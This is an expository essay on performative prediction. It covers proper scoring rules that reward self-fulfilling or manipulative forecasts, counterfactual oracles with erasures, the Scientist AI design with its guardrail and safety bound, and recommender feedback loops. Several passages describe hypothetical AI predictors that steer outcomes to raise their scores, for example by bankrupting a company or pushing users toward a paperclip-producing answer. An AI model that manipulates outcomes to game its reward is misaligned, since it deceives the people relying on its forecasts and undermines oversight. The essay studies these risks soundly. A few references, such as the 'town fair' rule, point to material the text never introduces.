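Even a system that only makes forecasts can change the world if people act on them. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, in which too many depositors withdraw their money at once. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this example to ask whether a forecaster paid for accuracy will be accurate. If the newspaper announces a run with probability p, the true probability becomes

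f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

### Three forecasts that come true

A forecast p is accurate once announced if f(p) = p. This requires one of the three brackets to be zero, so the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. A newspaper forecast of either 10% or 90% would be correct for the same bank, but the bank would be fairly safe after the first and very likely to suffer a run after the second.

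Suppose the newspaper announces a forecast, works out the true chance given that announcement, announces the new figure instead, and keeps repeating this correction. Starting from 55%, the forecasts fall to 53.8%, 52.3% and 50.5% in the first three corrections, reach 22% after ten, and settle at 10%. Starting from 65%, they rise to 83% after ten corrections and settle at 90%.

The slope of f at each fixed point, which measures the feedback strength there, explains this. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so each correction shrinks a small error. At 60% it is 1.225, so each correction makes a small error about 22% larger. A newspaper that announced exactly 60% would have no reason to change its forecast, but a newspaper that started with any other forecast would never reach 60% by correcting it.

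### The 1954 argument for public forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because publishing a forecast changes the economy. Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the counterargument in its simplest form in *Performative Prediction* (2023). The argument can be drawn in a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting true probability up the side. The curve of responses starts on the left edge, at or above the bottom corner, and ends on the right edge, at or below the top corner. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the announced probability equals the true one.

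For the bank, f(0) = 0.081, f(1) = 0.946, and f is continuous, so an accurate forecast must exist whatever the shape of the curve in between.

If the true chance of a run jumps as the announced chance changes, there may be no forecast that stays correct once announced. Suppose the central bank rescues the bank whenever the announced chance is above 50%, which cuts the true chance to 10%, and otherwise the true chance is 80%. Then every forecast is wrong, because any forecast above 50% is too high and any other is too low. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

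Even when an accurate forecast exists, the argument doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know people's whole response to the forecast, including how much they believe it. The paper also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. If everyone does what they expect others to do and fully believes the forecast, it can come true even when the forecaster's private prediction would have been wrong, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

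*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a method for finding calibrated forecasts, even when responses to a forecast jump. The method may choose among several forecasts at random. In the rescue example, a forecaster who covers many such banks could announce 50% with probability 4/7 and 50.1% with probability 3/7. Runs would then happen in 4/7 × 80% + 3/7 × 10% = 50% of cases, almost exactly as announced.

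But sorting the cases by forecast would show runs in 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. The algorithm Perdomo works through guarantees calibration only against tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, and such tests can barely distinguish 50% from 50.1%. So this accuracy is weaker than the accuracy discussed in the 1954 papers for a single forecast.

The 1954 argument also applies equally to good and bad fixed points. Depositors would much prefer the 10% forecast to the 90% one, but a false announcement of 0% would lower the risk further, to 8.1%. Calibration doesn't guarantee a good score either. Perdomo proves that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have as large a squared error as any alternative, because other forecasts would have produced more predictable outcomes.

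### What the quadratic score rewards

The newspaper might hope to get an accurate forecast by paying for one. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. It is proper if honest reporting is best when the forecast cannot affect the outcome, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The quadratic score is strictly proper. If outcome i happens, it pays

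2pᵢ − |p|²,

where pᵢ is the probability announced for that outcome and |p|² is the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities. For a run announced with probability p and a true chance q, the expected score works out as

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The last term is a penalty for inaccuracy. The other two measure how predictable the outcome is. They add up to 0.5 when q is 50% and to 1 when the outcome is certain. A forecaster that can't affect q can raise its score only by reducing the penalty, so it reports p = q. When q = f(p), the forecaster can also raise its score by making the outcome more predictable.

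| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the score doesn't favor the forecast that leaves the bank safer. Announcing that a run is certain scores higher than either, and no other forecast beats it. The announcement raises the true chance of a run to 94.6%. The score is 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. In the formula, predictability rises from 0.82 to 0.898, while the penalty for overstating the chance by 5.4 percentage points is only 0.006.

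The problem remains under a different proper scoring rule, though the numbers change. The logarithmic score is log pᵢ, so the penalty for false certainty has no limit. The report that maximizes the expected score is still about 97%, while the true chance is about 94%.

### How far the best report is from the truth

The bank has three fixed points, but even a forecaster with only one accurate forecast available may not give it. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response with feedback strength below 1 whose only fixed point is that probability, but where some other report scores higher.

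For example, suppose that announcing a forecast of p makes the true chance of a run f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06. The only fixed point is 60%, and repeatedly correcting the forecast leads there from any starting point. This honest forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.52, while forecasting a run with certainty makes the true chance 96% and raises the expected score to 0.92. When the feedback strength is close to 1, the true chance ends up close to almost any forecast, so the forecaster can pick a predictable outcome while losing little accuracy.

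Such cases are normal. Near a fixed point, a small change in the report hardly affects the accuracy penalty, but it does affect predictability. Under the quadratic score, the slope of the expected score at a fixed point p* is

4 × f′(p*) × (p* − 0.5),

where f′ is the feedback strength. A small lie in one direction or the other will therefore pay unless the fixed point is exactly 50% or the feedback strength there is exactly zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version: if nature draws the response at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an optimal report is a fixed point is zero. (The theorem leaves out reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.)

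They also limit how inaccurate an optimal report can be. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p, g(p) its slope, and γ its curvature at p. With two outcomes, every optimal report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |g(p)| / γ.

For the quadratic score, the right-hand side is |f′(p)| × |p − 0.5|. At p = 1, the feedback strength |f′(p)| is 0.265, so the limit on the error when announcing that a run is certain is about 13 percentage points. The actual error is 5.4 points.

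With two outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes |g|/γ small. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K, so a large enough K keeps the best report as close to the truth as the designer wants. The bank's feedback strength never exceeds 1.25, so K = 125 would keep the error within one percentage point.

The drawback is that some errors then matter far more than others. With K = 125, a given error lowers the score about a billion times as much when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They expect that an AI system trained on such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes are low. The rule also still favours some fixed points over others, and gives its highest score to a forecast near 90%. Applying it to the probability that no run happens would reverse this preference,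 but the designer would have to know beforehand whether high or low forecasts of a run are safer.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. The forecaster can shift its report between forecasts that would score equally well if honest, and some responses reward this shift by making the outcome more predictable. The unavoidable error is at least proportional to the feedback strength when that strength is small, though the lower bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove is only roughly 1.3% of the feedback strength.

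In their simulations, errors were larger under the quadratic score. For two outcomes, they made the true probability a linear function of the forecast, with slopes from 0 to 1. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest error reached the bound, which is 25 percentage points at a slope of 0.5. At steeper slopes the largest error fell, because nearly every forecast then comes close to making itself true.

For five outcomes, they drew 1,000 random linear responses and could solve 948 of them in the time allowed. The distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. A distance of 0.10 is about the result of moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Stronger feedback was weakly correlated with larger errors (0.31). These figures describe a forecaster that knows exactly how the world will respond and maximises its score perfectly. They show what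 the score rewards, and an actual forecaster that knew less would be less able to exploit it.

### Holding the outcome fixed while judging the report

Most of the remedies in the paper remove the forecaster's credit for making outcomes predictable. A forecast p* is performatively stable if it has the best expected score against the probabilities that it has itself brought about:

p* maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all p,

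where S(p, q) is the expected score of report p when the true probabilities are q. The second argument stays fixed while the forecaster compares reports. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. They include the bank's 60% forecast, even though repeated correction moves away from it, so "stable" here doesn't mean that the process returns after a disturbance.

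Developers can find a stable forecast by correcting it repeatedly or by using a suitable form of gradient training, which changes the forecast in small steps. Neither method gives the forecaster an incentive to prefer predictable outcomes. But whether the forecast settles at 10% or 90% then depends on its starting point, which is a poor basis for determining whether a bank fails. Developers can also restore the old incentive by accident if they try many training methods and keep the one with the highest total score, because this favours methods that produce forecasters that influence the outcome.

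No-regret learning applies the same idea to a long series of forecasts. Regret is how much higher the best possible forecaster's total score would be than the actual forecaster's, on the outcomes that the actual forecasts produced. A forecaster that always announces that a run is certain has an expected regret of about 0.006 per round, because a report of 94.6% would have scored 0.898 on the same outcomes. Always announcing 60% has no expected regret, even though it scores only 0.52.

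Under mild conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret shrinks to zero exactly when average inaccuracy does. The forecasts need not converge and could keep switching between 10% and 90%. The definition of regret also matters. If the best possible forecaster is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have produced, low regret leads back to the performatively optimal forecast, which here is that a run is certain.

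### Many small forecasters

A prediction market weakens the incentive by dividing the influence among traders. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits a forecast, and the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' capital. Depositors respond to the average, but each trader's pay depends on the accuracy of their own forecast. In equilibrium, a trader's error is at most the earlier bound times their share of the capital. For the bank and the quadratic score, a trader with 1% of the capital would be off by at most about 0.6 percentage points. If every trader's share is small, the published forecast is therefore close to a fixed point.

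One large trader can prevent this, and the small traders' forecasts may then be more accurate than the market's. The model assumes that everyone knows how depositors respond and that all traders report once, at the same time. It also leaves out traders with other interests, such as a bet against the bank. Even when the model's assumptions hold, the market could settle near any of the three fixed points.

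### Forecasts that depend on what people do

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the loop by giving a separate forecast for each possible response. In the rescue example, the pair "10% if the central bank steps in, 80% if it does not" is correct whatever the central bank decides. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show that a correct conditional forecast exists for every model with a given causal graph if and only if the response d-separates the forecast from the outcome. If depositors also react to the forecasts, this condition fails, because the forecasts then influence the outcome through the depositors as well as through the central bank. The forecaster would have to condition on the depositors' reactions too.

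Conditional forecasts create another opportunity for manipulation, since nobody can check the forecast for an action that no one takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from earlier work on decision markets, in which one action leads to a good outcome with probability 50% and another with probability 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.5. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance but is honest about the second, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to 0.625.

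Boeken and colleagues show that an ordinary scoring rule can reward a false forecast even for the action the decision maker takes. This can happen even when the forecast affects the outcome only through that action, if the decision maker responds to forecasts awkwardly enough.

Hudson's remedy is to make two or more forecasters compete. Each makes conditional forecasts and receives its own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome raises everyone's score equally, so the gain cancels out. Suppose one forecaster reports the false 20% for the first action, the other honestly reports 50%, and the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The decision maker takes the first action. The dishonest forecaster scores 0.32 and the honest one 0.5, so the dishonest one loses 0.18 after the subtraction. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the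 decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasters report honestly about it. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

Hudson also tested the method on small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition at first became more accurate across all the actions, then much less accurate, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation from models that had already learned it. The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information, and the experiments covered only these simulated problems. The method also gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate about actions not taken, unless the decision maker sometimes chooses at random.

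### Paying for something other than accuracy

If a single decision maker acts on the conditional forecasts, another option is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for that person. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small bonus for accuracy then makes the forecast for the chosen action accurate too. The bonus must be small enough that the forecaster never gains by recommending a worse action, so whoever sets it needs to know the smallest difference in value between any two actions. The decision maker must also put a value on every outcome, and people often want a neutral forecast to avoid having to do that. For forecasts with two outcomes, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation, in a model that allows audits.

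Boeken and colleagues' other repair removes the reward for predictability directly. The expected quadratic score consists of a predictability term and a penalty for inaccuracy, and they propose charging the forecaster only the penalty. This requires an estimate of the true probability. If n comparable cases follow the same forecast p, and a share r of them end in a run, the estimate of the squared error is

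(r − p)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1).

The second term corrects for random variation in r, so the estimate is right on average for any n of at least two. A single estimate can still be far off. For example, if the forecaster announces a 100% chance of a run at each of 20 similar banks and 19 of them have one, the formula gives 0.0025 − 0.0025 = 0, the same as the expected penalty for a perfect forecast.

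The method therefore suits frequent forecasts, such as daily traffic forecasts, better than a warning about one particular bank. It removes the advantage of announcing that a run is certain, because that forecast has an expected charge of 0.054², or about 0.003. But the expected charge is zero at every fixed point, so the forecaster still has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%.

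## A predictor trained without regard to the effects of its predictions

A newspaper that pays its forecaster for accuracy gives them a reason to influence what happens. A training process can create the same incentive without anyone intending it. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine whose only job is to predict events, and how it might come to shape them.

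*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar, et al., 2019) represents this worry with two causal graphs. In the graph for ordinary supervised learning, the system's score depends on its answer and on the state of the world, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world. Once in use, such a system keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on the world, even when they do.

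The second graph adds the missing arrow. If training scores a stock-price predictor's forecasts against prices recorded after traders have read them, the predictor can raise its score by moving the price. For example, it might forecast that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the forecast, the company may go bankrupt, and the predictor would receive a perfect score.

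### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a way to remove the incentive. They define an oracle as an AI system that can only answer questions. Their oracle forecasts some quantity F, such as a company's profit, and a random device determines what happens next.

1. Usually, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and then people read its forecast.
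2. Occasionally, the device hides the forecast from everyone, which the paper calls an erasure. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can be rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads, so it does best by reporting E(F | erasure), the average value of F in those cases. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, even if it is far more intelligent than they are, as long as it can't manipulate the automated scorer.

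A predictor trained this way can be wrong when people read its forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies made between 0 and 25. If people read it, a company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and the company then makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate. The network's average squared error fell to zero for hidden forecasts, but the profit rule implies that it settles at about 19 for published ones.

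Erasures also make learning slow, since an oracle whose forecasts are erased 1% of the time learns from only one forecast in a hundred. People must also make sure that each erased forecast has an outcome to score it against. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, they have to test it even when they can't see the forecast. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and forecast what happens when people read the second one's answer.

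People who want a warning often want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes that people will act on the forecasts and so make them false. In its version of the oracle, erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The quality of the forecast then depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads it.

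### Learning from a fixed record of who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI, in which training never scores a forecast by the effects of releasing it. The paper gives requirements, arguments and proofs, but no working system.

The first step changes the training data. Most text goes in as a record that somebody made a claim. For instance, an entry would read "The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward." The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements go in as facts.

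The predictor must also give a probability to the claim x itself, since somebody may say x because x is true. A user can then ask whether x is true instead of what people would say about it. Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing, and Bengio and colleagues worry that they also pick up human drives. The predictor therefore would not start from an existing language model, so developers would give up a great deal of training they have already paid for.

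Training then aims at a fixed target, the Bayesian posterior

P(y | x, D),

where D is the dataset, y the statement in question and x the information supplied with it. The target depends only on D and on a broad prior over causal models of the world. Developers may not reward, rank or select predictors by the effects of their answers. This rules out more than reinforcement learning. Developers also can't save several versions during training and keep the one whose published forecasts turned out best.

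### Swapping the possible futures

Bengio and colleagues express this indifference to effects as a symmetry. They consider every way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if applying any such swap throughout a predictor's answers doesn't change how training treats the predictor.

One of their examples shows what the symmetry can prevent. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. It steps right with whatever probability the predictor announces, within limits of 25% and 75%. Every forecast within those limits is accurate, so a perfectly calibrated predictor could still steer the marker towards 5 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

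Here, swapping left and right leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor that respects this symmetry must therefore announce 50% at 0, and its forecast at −3 must mirror its forecast at 3. It can't steer towards 5 from every position, but it could still steer towards 0, as the paper acknowledges, so the protection against steering depends on which symmetries the situation has.

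The paper proves that the Bayesian posterior always has this symmetry. A half-trained predictor generally won't have it, because its errors can be asymmetric, so the requirement applies to the training process. Exactly how the symmetry relates to the simpler rule against rewarding effects is still open.

### Leaving the choice of forecast to separate code

A released forecast can still change the world, and the predictor has to be able to predict how. The design treats the release as an intervention, as the corrected imitating agent treats its own actions. For the bank, the predictor estimates

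P(run | do(the newspaper announces p)),

which is the response curve f(p). Setting the announcement to 90% changes the estimate of what depositors will do, but not the estimate of the bank's past losses. During training, no correction may pass back through the announced number into the predictor.

Separate code, which the paper calls the scaffold, decides which forecast to release. It searches for a fixed point of the predictor's estimates, which for the bank could be 10%, 60% or 90%. If it finds several, it must choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm.

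A safety check called the guardrail then compares releasing the forecast with saying nothing. Suppose a run has a 10% chance if the newspaper stays silent. Announcing 90% would multiply the odds of a run by 81, and announcing 60% would multiply them by 13.5. If the guardrail lets a forecast at most double the odds, it blocks both. The 10% forecast leaves the odds unchanged, so the guardrail allows it.

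The scaffold can also set the announcement to "no prediction" to estimate what would happen if no forecast were announced, which is what erasures were meant to show. This doesn't require waiting for hidden forecasts, but it does rely on the predictor's causal model.

### What the safety bound covers

Training will never match the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely it is to produce a predictor whose errors let serious harm past the guardrail. They fix a harmful event and call a predictor dangerous if releasing its checked answers raises the log odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. At every step of training,

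P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised predictors are sorted into narrow bands by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra once C exists. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and the paper offers arguments for this instead of proofs. Nobody can compute either number directly in practice. A search for dangerous predictors could show that R is large, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it is small.

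The paper argues that C is small because training has no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. It argues that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In its example, serious harm requires the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

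The paper gives this number only as an illustration. The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, which matters because a neural network's errors are often related. One mistake, such as treating a certain kind of flattery as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of the predictors in some band made that mistake, R would be at least 1%. According to an appendix to the paper, R may not be small if the harmful errors lie in directions in which predictors with similar losses commonly differ.

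A single error by the predictor may be enough to cause a bank run. Suppose the scaffold has found only the 90% forecast, and the predictor wrongly estimates the risk of a run at 85% if no forecast is announced. Announcing 90% then seems to multiply the odds of a run by only about 1.6, so the forecast passes. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones, and they exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

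They also need the ideal predictor to be safe when the guardrail is in place, and checking each release does not ensure this. A thousand forecasts that each raise the log odds of harm by 0.01 could together raise them by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. The bound also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it can't include a hazard that the data don't reveal.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts without an incentive

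In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a forum post replying to Demski's story, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that a machine of this kind would not make self-fulfilling forecasts by default, because it can't use its own forecast as an input before the forecast exists. A stock analyst might check whether a column will still be right after investors read it, but plain prediction doesn't include this extra step. Removing the reward for steering might still not be enough, and the post offered $100 for a clear explanation of how such a machine could go wrong.

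Lukas Finnveden replied that the answer depends on how the predictor is trained. If it learns from a fixed set of situations and outcomes, its forecasts can't change the outcomes it is scored against. If it forecasts real events and is scored afterwards, training will favour versions that find fixed points. Scientist AI avoids this problem by training only on a fixed dataset.

Demski's own reply doesn't depend on the score. In this example, someone who tends to do what the machine predicts keeps asking it what they will do next. The first forecasts describe the person's habits, the person then follows those habits more closely, and the machine learns the stronger pattern. The forecasts and the person's behavior settle on a fixed point, although the learning algorithm never searches for one. If the machine could predict this process, it might forecast the end result immediately.

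In a follow-up post, John_Maxwell described another way the machine could arrive at a fixed point. Suppose its model of the world includes a system, possibly the machine itself, whose forecasts always seem to come true. To predict an event that depends on that system's forecast, the machine searches for a scenario in which the forecast and the outcome agree. Any such scenario is a fixed point.

Bunthut, who won the prize, gave an example in which a strange belief determines which fixed point a machine picks. The machine believes that the box on the user's desk, which is actually the machine, makes self-fulfilling forecasts that lead to as many paperclips as possible. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. The answer affects how hard the user works to protect the records, so several answers could come true. The machine gives the lowest of them because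 a user with insecure records will buy more paper and paperclips. The forecast is correct, so the outcome gives the machine no reason to drop its belief.

Scientist AI has a partial defence against this. The estimate of what follows from announcing 60% doesn't depend on any belief about which forecast the system usually releases, because the intervention sets the announcement, and the scaffold chooses which forecast to release. If the data led the predictor to infer the existence of a hidden agent with harmful aims, Bengio and colleagues expect this inference to appear in its explanations and raise its estimates of harm, which would make the guardrail stricter.

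The defence requires the predictor to have learned how announcements affect outcomes, and its own track record could mislead it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* notes that a history of accuracy seems to count in a predictor's favour even when nobody knows why it succeeds. If runs have followed 90% of the forecasts that gave a run a 90% chance, the depositors may have reacted to the forecasts, or the banks may already have been weak. A predictor might learn that whatever probability the system announces turns out to be accurate. It would then estimate P(run | do(announce p)) = p for every p, and the scaffold would treat every forecast as a fixed point.

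Bengio and colleagues suggest running small tests in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the data. If the testers varied the announcements at random, the results would distinguish between the two explanations, at least where people respond in the tests as they would in a real bank run.

### When the next dataset contains the effects

The dataset stays fixed only during a single training run. Developers may record the effects of one predictor's forecasts and include them in the training data for the next predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current run doesn't reward the predictor for influencing future data. Their reply addresses the incentive, but forecasts could still drift from one run to the next.

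In a comment on John_Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple model of such drift. A predictor assumes that its forecasts have no effect. Each round it forecasts A or B at random, with the probability it assigns to each. If it forecasts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it forecasts B, B always happens. When the predictor assigns A probability p, A happens with probability 0.99p. The only fixed point is p = 0, so the predictor ends up always forecasting B, even though it gets no reward for doing so.

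Getting there would take an extremely long time, though. If the predictor gives every past round equal weight, p shrinks on average in proportion to n⁻⁰·⁰¹ after n rounds, so halving it takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds. Over any realistic period, the forecasts depend mostly on which outcomes happened to come up early.

Scientist AI could do better, because its data can include which forecast the system released. If earlier versions had released both A and B, the next predictor could learn that the outcome follows the forecast. If they had released only B, it could not learn from the data what effect a forecast of A would have. The paper's accuracy argument depends on the data eventually becoming informative enough about causes, but nothing in the design ensures that the scaffold releases different forecasts.

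Two predictors that receive information about each other's forecasts can also move towards a fixed point together, even if neither has a model of itself. The safety bound covers only a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors to future work.

### Choosing which forecast comes true

The scaffold still has to choose a fixed point. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but say the choice will at least follow rules people can inspect. For the bank, a rule of choosing the least harmful fixed point would select 10%, provided the scaffold has found it. The scaffold could miss it by starting from a bad guess and repeatedly correcting it, so it should try the whole range of possible announcements.

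Other choices are harder. Suppose forecasting that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning an election would make the chance 40%, and forecasting 60% would make it 60%. Both forecasts would be accurate, and people may not agree that either result is harmful, but the scaffold's choice between them would change the candidate's chances. The paper leaves designers to define harm, and concedes that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

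In the paper, the scaffold can release the forecast closest to a fixed point if none exists. This could go badly in the earlier example of a central bank that rescues the bank only if the announced risk is above 50%. Announcing 50% leaves the true risk at 80%, a gap of 30 percentage points. Announcing 51% brings the true risk down to 10%, but the gap is 41 points. The closest match is therefore 50%, even though announcing it makes a run eight times as likely as announcing 51% would.

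The guardrail might not trigger, because the risk without a forecast is also 80% if the central bank does nothing in that case too. A rule that put safety first would select the 51% forecast, even though the scaffold could calculate that this forecast would be less accurate. The designers would have to decide whether to allow a loss of accuracy for the sake of safety.

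## A recommender retrained on the viewing it caused

Scientist AI would train on a fixed dataset, so that its answers can't change the data used to score them. A video platform, by contrast, normally predicts how many minutes visitors will spend on each video, displays the videos with the highest predictions most prominently, and later retrains its model on the viewing that followed. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks whether such a platform ends up measuring what viewers like or only what it has been promoting.

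In Hardt's model, the average time that visitors spend on a video is

viewing = αf* + βf.

Here f* is the video's intrinsic appeal, f is the platform's current prediction, and α and β measure how much each one matters. Hardt calls f* a stable signal because it doesn't depend on the platform's model.

### Predictions that settle and predictions that run away

Suppose visitors watched a video for m minutes on average. The platform chooses its new prediction a to make

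(a − m)² + δa²

as small as possible. The number δ sets a penalty on large predictions, which engineers often add to stop a model from fitting noise. The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, and it is zero when a = m / (1 + δ). Putting in the formula for viewing gives the retraining rule

f' = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ).

This is the same rule as for the town fair, with a feedback strength of β / (1 + δ). For a video with αf* = 1 minute, β = 0.5 and no penalty, the prediction settles at 2 minutes, which is accurate but twice the viewing time the video's appeal would bring by itself.

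If β = 1.2, the fixed point is again at −5, and each retraining moves the prediction further from it. A prediction that starts at 0 reaches 26 minutes after ten retrainings and 187 after twenty. The fixed point is undesirable anyway, because it is −5 times each video's appeal, and a model that predicted those values would rank the least appealing video first.

A penalty of δ = 1 stabilises the loop by making the model underestimate. The rule becomes f' = 0.5 + 0.6f, which settles at 1.25 minutes. Visitors then watch for 1 + 1.2 × 1.25 = 2.5 minutes, so the model permanently predicts half the actual viewing time.

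With a penalty, the model can still rank videos correctly. Suppose video A has an appeal of 1 minute and a first prediction of 10, and video B has an appeal of 2 and a first prediction of 0. With β = 1.2 and no penalty, A stays ahead of B forever because the initial error keeps growing. With a penalty of δ = 1, the effect of the first predictions shrinks by 40% at each retraining. B overtakes A at the fifth retraining, and the predictions settle at 2.5 for B and 1.25 for A.

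Hardt concludes that retraining can recover the ranking of videos by appeal even when the platform influences clicks much more than appeal does. If only the ranking matters, the platform can also rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. The predictions then line up with the videos' appeal for any positive β, unless they start exactly opposite to it. If display accounts for 90% of clicks and appeal for 10%, Hardt's measure of the remaining misalignment at least halves every seven retrainings.

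But the ranking is guaranteed to match the videos' appeal only if feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose A has an appeal of 1 and β = 1.2, while B has an appeal of 1.2 and β = 0.2, perhaps because its thumbnail is dull. With δ = 1, their predictions settle at 1.25 and 0.67, so the model ranks A above B even though B has more appeal. Raising the penalty δ above 5.2 would correct the order, but the model would then predict less than a sixth of the true viewing time.

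The derivation also assumes that every video keeps getting some views. If the platform stops showing a video, retraining has no new data to correct a prediction that was too low. Lenders have a similar problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that their new data may cover only the loans they approved.

### Measuring the feedback from two retrainings

Data from a single deployed model can't separate appeal from promotion. If a model predicts 2 minutes and visitors watch for 2, the appeal could be 1 minute with β = 0.5, or 2 minutes with β = 0.

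Two retrainings can separate the appeal from β, because each change in the prediction is β / (1 + δ) times the previous change. With β = 1.2 and δ = 1, a prediction that starts at 0 moves to 0.5 and then to 0.8. The changes are 0.5 and 0.3, so their ratio is 0.6. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ gives β = 1.2, and the appeal can then be calculated from the first retraining as 2 × 0.5 − 1.2 × 0 = 1. The platform could now calculate the fixed point and skip the remaining retrainings. It has to do this before the predictions settle, because afterwards there are no changes to compare.

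Each deployment intervenes on the prediction, but the deployments happen at different times, so anything else that changes in between is a confounder. Suppose predictions have no effect, and a video's appeal rises from 1 minute to 1.5 because its subject is in the news. Without a penalty, the predictions go from 0 to 1 to 1.5. A constant appeal of 1 with β = 0.5 would produce the same numbers. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates β when appeal or feedback drifts. Running two models at once on randomly chosen groups of visitors would avoid this problem.

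Even then, the visitors in a test may respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that influence both a training sample and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite, so the model looks most accurate on the data its developers can check. The paper proves limits on the resulting error and applies them to German data on job seekers. There, the limits get looser as the predictions send more people into job training, so developers can be less sure of what they have learned about a population when their model changes it more.

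### When retraining converges

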